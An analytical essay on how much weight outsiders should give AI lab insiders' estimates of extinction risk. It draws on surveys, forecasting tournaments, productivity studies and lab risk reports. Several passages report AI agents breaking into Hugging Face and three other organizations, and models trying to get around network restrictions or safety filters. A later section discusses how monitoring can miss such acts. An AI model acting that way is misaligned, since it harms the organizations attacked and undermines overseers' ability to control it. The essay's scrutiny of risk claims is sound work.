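Hiring can fill a company with people who share the same mistaken belief. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company whose plan carries a 10% risk of extinction. Researchers' estimates of that risk vary at random, and the company ends up employing the ones who think it is low enough to accept. Every employee then sincerely agrees that the plan is fine, even though nobody set out to hire people who believed that.

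The same process can produce worry. In a hypothetical pool of 90 researchers, 30 put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 30 at 10% and 30 at 30%, for an average of 14%. A lab famous for its concern about safety hires 5 from the calmest group, 10 from the middle and 25 from the most worried, so its staff average 21.5%. A lab that worried people avoid hires 25, 10 and 5 from the same groups, so its staff average 7.5%. An outsider who surveyed both might think that staff at the first lab had seen something frightening and staff at the second something comforting, when hiring produced the whole difference.

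An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay called selection at OpenAI "very real" and guessed that many people who fear extinction refuse to join, and that people who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The employee also thought that the vast majority of colleagues didn't take extinction risk seriously, and that probably most didn't really take human-level AI seriously either. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, selection makes OpenAI's staff less worried than AI researchers in general. At Anthropic, which asks applicants about its mission, selection probably makes staff more worried.

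So the net direction has to be measured. A lab could ask new employees for their estimates on their first day, ask again each year, and follow up with those who leave. If the same people became more worried after seeing unreleased models, hiring couldn't explain the change, although the influence of new friends still might.

Friendship and shared reading also link insiders' errors. People who live in the same city, have read the same few books on AI risk, and discuss them with each other at work and at parties will tend to miss the same objections.

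Language models are an extreme example of how shared reading can make opinions less independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers a standard survey question about extinction. The paper includes a warning that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. The answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 separate opinions. Lab employees aren't trained on each other's forecasts, but they do read them, which can also make their forecasts less independent.

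When people who disagree with their colleagues leave a lab, agreement among the staff rises even though no one has learned anything new. The OpenAI employee said that people there were rarely fired for caring about extinction, and that most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. A researcher who isn't worried about extinction might leave a lab full of worried people for the same reason.

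Some features of the labs also make insiders' errors more independent. The same employee said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year and had splintered into "little googletowns and amazontowns", where people from other companies kept their old culture. Teams in large companies tend not to talk to each other, which makes it less likely that everyone picks up the same mistake.

Another commenter found it worrying that so many people at different AI companies think their own company would do more good with its power than whichever company would replace it. They can't all be right, however many of them agree, so this seems a fairly clear case of a shared error.

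### What the large surveys measured

Katja Grace has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which her team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

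The team asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, because some people gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

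Most of these people are not insiders. The team thinks researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented, because labs now publish less at those venues. Neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio's account gives separate figures for industry and academia. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the median was at least 5% in both, but "industry" includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

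So the survey can't show whether insiders are more worried than other researchers, but it does show that people can arrive at a figure like 10% without seeing an unreleased model. That somewhat weakens the case for deferring to Hubinger because of what he has seen. The two figures measure different things, though. His 10% is for everyone dying within a decade, while the survey's figure covers a broader outcome and, in the general version of the question, has no deadline. The survey also makes it hard to dismiss such numbers as something only lab employees say.

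A low response rate matters if worried people were more likely to reply. Suppose that researchers who would answer 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as others. They would then make up about a quarter of the people invited, compared with half of those who replied. That would still leave thousands of researchers with a high estimate.

To avoid drawing mainly people interested in AI risk, the team mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the 2023 invitation and paid respondents. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

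As AI Impacts argues, this last result shows that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the median. But it also makes the median look less like expertise. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer may just be a convenient round number for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Hundreds of people can independently pick such a number and still tell an outsider very little about the risk.

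O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and analyzed surveys from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the share naming existential risk was similar in academia and industry.

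Portfolio points out that the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake videos. The 3% therefore doesn't show that the other 97% think the risk is small.

O'Donovan and colleagues did find one difference between sectors, with researchers in companies more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Of the findings in the two surveys, this comes closest to showing that people nearer the industry are calmer. The difference could reflect what company researchers know, what they have at stake or who chooses to work in a company. Most of those companies were also probably not frontier labs.

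### The letter and the videos

Insiders signed July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to pace AI development. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, when a GitHub user saved it on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

Nearly half of the letter's signatories worked at Anthropic, although Google is many times larger. To compare the labs properly, an outsider would need to know how many people at each one saw the letter and decided not to sign. She would also want to separate researchers from other staff, since those who signed include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

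Signers also didn't have to estimate the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might sign because tools for slowing down seem like a worthwhile precaution, and someone who puts it at 50% because they seem better than nothing. The letter is good evidence that many employees of rival companies want the option of a slower pace, but not that they all share Hubinger's forecast.

Researchers in general have been more divided about pace. When Grace's team asked them in December 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may have shifted between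 the two surveys, but they asked different questions, so we can't tell how much by comparing their results.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed, as did several of its other founders. That gave ambitious employees there a reason to sign unrelated to AI risk, though it doesn't mean those who signed were insincere. A Meta employee's signature may be stronger evidence, because Meta's head has dismissed such fears, but Meta AI's chief scientist signed as well.

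Palisade Research's video interviews give much more detail about what individual insiders believe, but they are a worse guide to how many believe it. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Palisade says the sample is not representative because it found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented.

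The formula for the effective number doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that nobody picked the twelve estimates for their content. Even if the twelve people's errors were unrelated, choosing them because they wanted to talk about the danger would give a misleading picture of what their colleagues think. Similarly, 59 people who had attended a 2026 meeting for leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but a low figure would be surprising from people who had chosen that career.

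Not all the interviewees gave an estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. But The Jerusalem Post reported that Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would end up curing cancer, taking every job or leaving us "maybe all dead". Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

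Nanda, Phuong, Hubinger and Coxon had all signed the July letter, so a reader who treats the letter, the September posts and the videos as three separate bodies of evidence counts some people twice.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

If insiders tend to make the same mistakes, estimates from people outside their circle are more useful than another dozen from within it. But estimates often refer to different events and deadlines. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from insiders. Geoffrey Irving put extinction at about 50% without a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging figures like these would produce a number that doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

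Outside estimates vary just as much in what they cover. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that uses AI systems as forecasters. Its forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from late 2025, reports estimates that sound much higher. The experts thought that under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and fraud or a bad software failure could conceivably cause losses that large without killing anyone.

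IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of experts who rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. This process can correct individual mistakes, but it also makes the final answers less independent. IDM also cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

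| Source of the estimate | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in the general version | Median 10% |
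| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
| Panel of 272 experts | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

The Outlook's figures are the easiest to compare with Hubinger's, because both have deadlines. If the risk rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, the Outlook's upper limit for 2036 is a little under 2%. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times as high, and for a worse event, so the Outlook doesn't support it.

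It isn't strong evidence against him either. AI forecasters may have learned from much of the same text, so several of them could provide little more evidence than one. They may also be less independent of the labs than they look, since the choices developers make when aligning a model can affect its answer, according to the study of 241 models. The tournament's 3% came from people, but it dates from 2022, before most of the progress that worries insiders now.

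### When agreement crosses rival interests

The economics paper *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines when a decision maker benefits from consulting a second biased expert. The two experts advise him in turn. Both know the truth, but each wants him to choose something other than what is best for him. If they are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, he always does better by consulting both, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. If they can also rebut each other, he may learn the whole truth.

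Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts know the answer and that the decision maker knows which way each expert is biased. Neither assumption holds for AI catastrophe, but the hypothetical insiders described earlier show that opposed interests still help. Insiders who benefit from reassurance warn 40% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. For insiders who benefit from alarm, the rates are 90% and 60%. One warning raised an outsider's estimate of the danger from 20% to 33% when the outsider thought it equally likely to have come from either kind of insider.

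Suppose a colleague of the first insider, with the same interests, then warns her too. Both of them might be profiting from alarm, so the likelihood ratio for the two warnings together is

(0.5 × 0.40² + 0.5 × 0.90²) / (0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.60²) ≈ 2.7

and she should move only to 40%. Now suppose the second warning comes from someone whose interests are opposed to the first insider's. She still doesn't know which of them profits from alarm, but she knows that they don't both. The ratio becomes

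(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.60) = 12

and she should move to 75%. Reassurances work the same way. Two from people with the same interests lower her estimate to 8%, and two from people with opposed interests lower it to about 4%.

This assumes that nothing except their interests links the two speakers. If they learned about AI risk from the same books, their agreement is weaker evidence. Opposed interests also protect her mainly against bias, so both speakers could still be wrong out of ignorance.

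Agreement between rival labs is often weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, but both gain if the public thinks AI is powerful and its makers can control it, so alarm about AI could help both of them sell their products. An outsider learns more when a lab agrees with someone who would benefit from contradicting it, such as a victim of an accident, a former employee who has denounced the company, or an evaluator whose reputation depends on finding problems.

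Outsiders already have some agreement between people with different interests. OpenAI and the outside investigators both concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though only OpenAI had a strong reason to play the attack down. Coxon, Hubinger and Huang also have very different interests, but all three think that current models are not about to wipe out humanity, so an outsider can be fairly confident of that. They disagree about the next decade, and more signatures from people who think like Hubinger would do little to settle that disagreement.

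## How insiders' past judgments have turned out

A record of insiders' past judgments might help outsiders where more signatures wouldn't. Goldman thought such a record could be the best evidence an outsider has about an expert, and lab insiders have been making claims with dates attached for long enough that outsiders can check some of them. Outsiders should score each kind of judgment separately, because a researcher could be good at forecasting what next year's models will do, poor at judging how much her own tools help her, and untested on whether AI will hurt anyone.

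### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The best-known comparison of subject experts with proven forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months from June 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, with incentives to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the experts as coming from various fields relevant to existential risk, so many were not AI specialists, let alone lab insiders. The two groups' forecasts barely converged. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI this century was 3%, while Longterm Wiki gives the superforecasters' median as 0.38%.

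Nobody can score those two figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
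| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The experts' true advantage is much smaller, because the results aren't independent: anyone who underestimated AI in general would have been wrong about all four.

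The AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI questions, but over all 38 questions the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Climate experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had said $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The climate experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by machines. In both fields the specialists expected more technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known more, or they may have shared an enthusiasm for their subject at a time when it happened to advance quickly.

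Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert's forecasts were still substantially too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have made this mistake every year. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of 2026. By November an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help. Alexander notes that some experts don't think this is a general failure. Still, people who expected fast progress, including many lab insiders, have mostly been closer to the truth than people who didn't.

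But insiders can also overestimate how quickly AI will change things. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported this as a threat to programmers' jobs. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also found no such change across the industry.

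Amodei disagreed. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

The most careful scoring is in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It generously treats the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, a minority of teams had reached 90%, but the company-wide share of merged code (code that becomes part of the shared product) was more like 50%. Counting every throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%, though few listeners would have understood Amodei that way. Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had failed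 and guessed that it would come true after 9 to 15 months. In June 2026, fifteen months after Amodei spoke, the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code, but it took at least twice as long as he predicted. By the following summer, someone who had dismissed the forecast as hype would have been further from the truth. His later claim to have been right is more worrying than the miss, because outsiders can't see the code to check it, whereas they can correct for a forecaster who is regularly early. Redwood Research advises putting little trust in his offhand remarks and more in precise claims in Anthropic's formal publications, which more people check.

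Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Nardo (2026) goes through its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and counts the following predictions as right. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents. He expected companies to be earning enough by 2023 to pay for training runs that cost over $100 million. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

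The story's political predictions were much less accurate. Kokotajlo predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet that split into separate ideological networks. He has since said that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion and that propaganda grew less than he had feared. The scoring comes from Kokotajlo himself, Nardo, and a separate evaluation on the same forum, so all the judges move in circles that admire him. But the scoring is more believable because it includes these misses, which a judge who wanted to flatter him would have left out.

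Kokotajlo made these forecasts without inside access, so they are evidence for his judgment and not for the value of working at a lab. Nardo attributes successes like his largely to taking a few steadily rising graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. The tournament supports this, because a simple formula that extended the current trend did better there than the individual forecasters, and any outsider could have used that formula.

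OpenAI's forecast about itself is harder to score. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and announced the result.

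By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of its human researchers. As eWeek observed, that measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported that somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. These results are consistent with the announcement, since interns also need supervision, but the definition is so loose that it is hard to say what result would have counted as failure.

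### Judgments of their own work

METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools also tested whether people can tell how much AI helped them with work they had just finished, which doesn't require forecasting. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had actually made them 19% slower.

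These developers had years of practice and finished most tasks within hours, but they were wrong about whether AI was helping or hurting. They did not work at frontier labs, and the tools have improved a lot since. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant thought anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. He also said he had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study because he might have had to do them without AI.

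From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a follow-up experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The results are also unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding people up by early 2026, possibly by much more than these figures suggest, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much.

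So the early slowdown has probably gone, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging how AI affects their work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers early that year how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. They also thought it had already been 1.3 times in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, but the developers in the trial would have said something similar. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

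METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. METR suspects they had learned from the earlier study to give lower estimates. If so, people can become better judges of their own work after seeing it measured.

According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent thought the Mythos Preview model had raised their output about fourfold. Yet in July, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress.

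Both could be true. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that half four times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. Here it gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. She produces four times as much code, but her project moves only 1.6 times as fast, because she still has to wait for chips, results and colleagues. An outsider who heard "four times" and pictured Anthropic doing four years' research in one would be badly misled by an honest answer.

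Anthropic had relied on a similar survey in a risk report earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated AI research and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions badly. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

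In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which doesn't depend on how productive its employees feel. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index, which uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

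Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. The models might give AI too much credit, or treat a confident message as proof that a job was finished. But if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, generous ratings would have inflated February's figure too, so they cast less doubt on the rise than on the level. The METR staff who now have access to Anthropic's systems could resolve much of the doubt by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's answers.

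### Warnings and reassurances about harm

People who think labs raise false alarms often cite GPT-2, a language model that by current standards could barely write a coherent page. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

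The danger from that model was evidently small. But OpenAI never gave a probability, so it is hard to say how wrong it was. If it had correctly estimated a 10% chance of serious misuse, there would still have been none nine times in ten. The delay may also have prevented some harm, though probably not much, since little happened once the full model was out. OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda, so the episode is little evidence of how well its staff judge the risk of extinction.

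Kokotajlo made a similar mistake about propaganda two years later. He and OpenAI both correctly predicted that machines would soon write fluent text, but expected it to do more damage, and sooner, than it did. During the same years, forecasters were underestimating what AI could do. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that someone can be right about a capability and still overestimate the harm, which depends on how many people want to misuse the capability and how everyone else reacts.

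The clearest written reassurances are Anthropic's ratings of the risk that its models will act against people's intentions and contribute to a disaster. Anthropic called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company also rated the risk from that model "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic used "very low" again for Opus 5 in July 2026. The rating in its September system card was "low".

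Anthropic's descriptions of the risk hardly changed over that period, although the models changed enormously. One chance in 300 and one in a million are both "very low", so the risk could have grown a thousandfold without the company changing its wording. Outsiders can learn something from the fact that every change was towards higher risk, but they can't score the ratings because Anthropic hasn't said what probability it has in mind.

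Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July. Later that month, it disclosed that Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally) had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. This disclosure, about a week after the card was published, may appear to contradict the card's "very low" risk assessment.

But in the card, Anthropic was rating the risk of misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe", which is much worse than a break-in. The intrusions at three organizations were serious, but they didn't raise the odds of such a catastrophe, so they don't refute Anthropic's rating.

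It could still be evidence against him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is far above Anthropic's rating. She expects to hear of break-ins like these 90% of the time if it is and 60% if it isn't, since powerful models in badly built tests will sometimes escape either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her 10% becomes 14%. If the landlord had based his confidence on sprinklers that then failed to go off, she should raise her estimate much more. So the most useful question about a breach is whether the company relied on the failed safeguard when it called the risk low.

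Anthropic's reasons include its monitoring. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and no cases of the model evading oversight. But a company can only count what its monitors catch, and OpenAI's had missed the attack on Hugging Face that same month. The totals are also large. Mint reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that its systems blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 of them to people. Employees who say the models are behaving well are therefore relying on software to review nearly all the evidence and select what they see.

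A year without a catastrophe doesn't show that the ratings were right either. Suppose "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.99% if Anthropic is right, and 99% if the true risk is 1 in 100. At constant risk, it would take about 70 such years to double the odds that Anthropic is right. But the risk probably isn't constant. As thezvi argues, models become more capable faster than people learn to align them, so the danger can keep rising while nothing goes wrong.

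### Whether the skill carries over

The tournament is the only direct test of whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. An outsider therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

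Nobody has yet shown a link between this skill and good judgment about extinction, but these results don't rule one out. Many of the 38 questions were about climate or weapons, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect.

Amodei's forecast about code illustrates the same gap. The Redwood post's author had expected the forecast to fail and claimed a little over one bit of credit, meaning that the author's view had made what happened about twice as likely as Amodei's had. But the author puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, not much below Amodei's 25% for a very bad outcome. An outsider who trusted the author over Amodei because of the code forecast would therefore still be almost as worried as one who trusted Amodei.

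Forecasters can do worse on questions only slightly different from the ones they are good at. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. According to Alexander, when the institute tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won, they did significantly worse. Its researchers now study this with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. The real world can't be rerun this way, and forecasts of catastrophe depend on many conditions about what companies and governments will do.

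A good record on capabilities should therefore count for the capabilities part of a forecast. If Kokotajlo says that AI will automate most research by a certain date, his record is a reason to listen. His record on politics is a reason to be more careful when he predicts how governments will respond. Neither record is evidence either way on whether a superintelligence would turn on people. Hubinger's 10% depended most on that step, and there is no trend to extrapolate for it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's instincts support the same conclusion.

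Events in the next few years will add to the record. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as Redwood Research noted. That deadline is now very close. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves time to agree on a definition and an outside judge. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists.

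All of these mostly test forecasts of capability. To find out whether insiders can judge danger, outsiders need forecasts of harms that are small enough to happen often. A lab could publish how many times it expects its agents to break into other people's systems over the next year, or how many serious problems it expects an outside evaluator to find that its own monitoring missed. If it expected one break-in and there were four, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because four or more would happen only about 2% of the time if incidents were independent and averaged one a year. If safety researchers predicted twenty and there was one, that would be evidence that they overestimate the danger.
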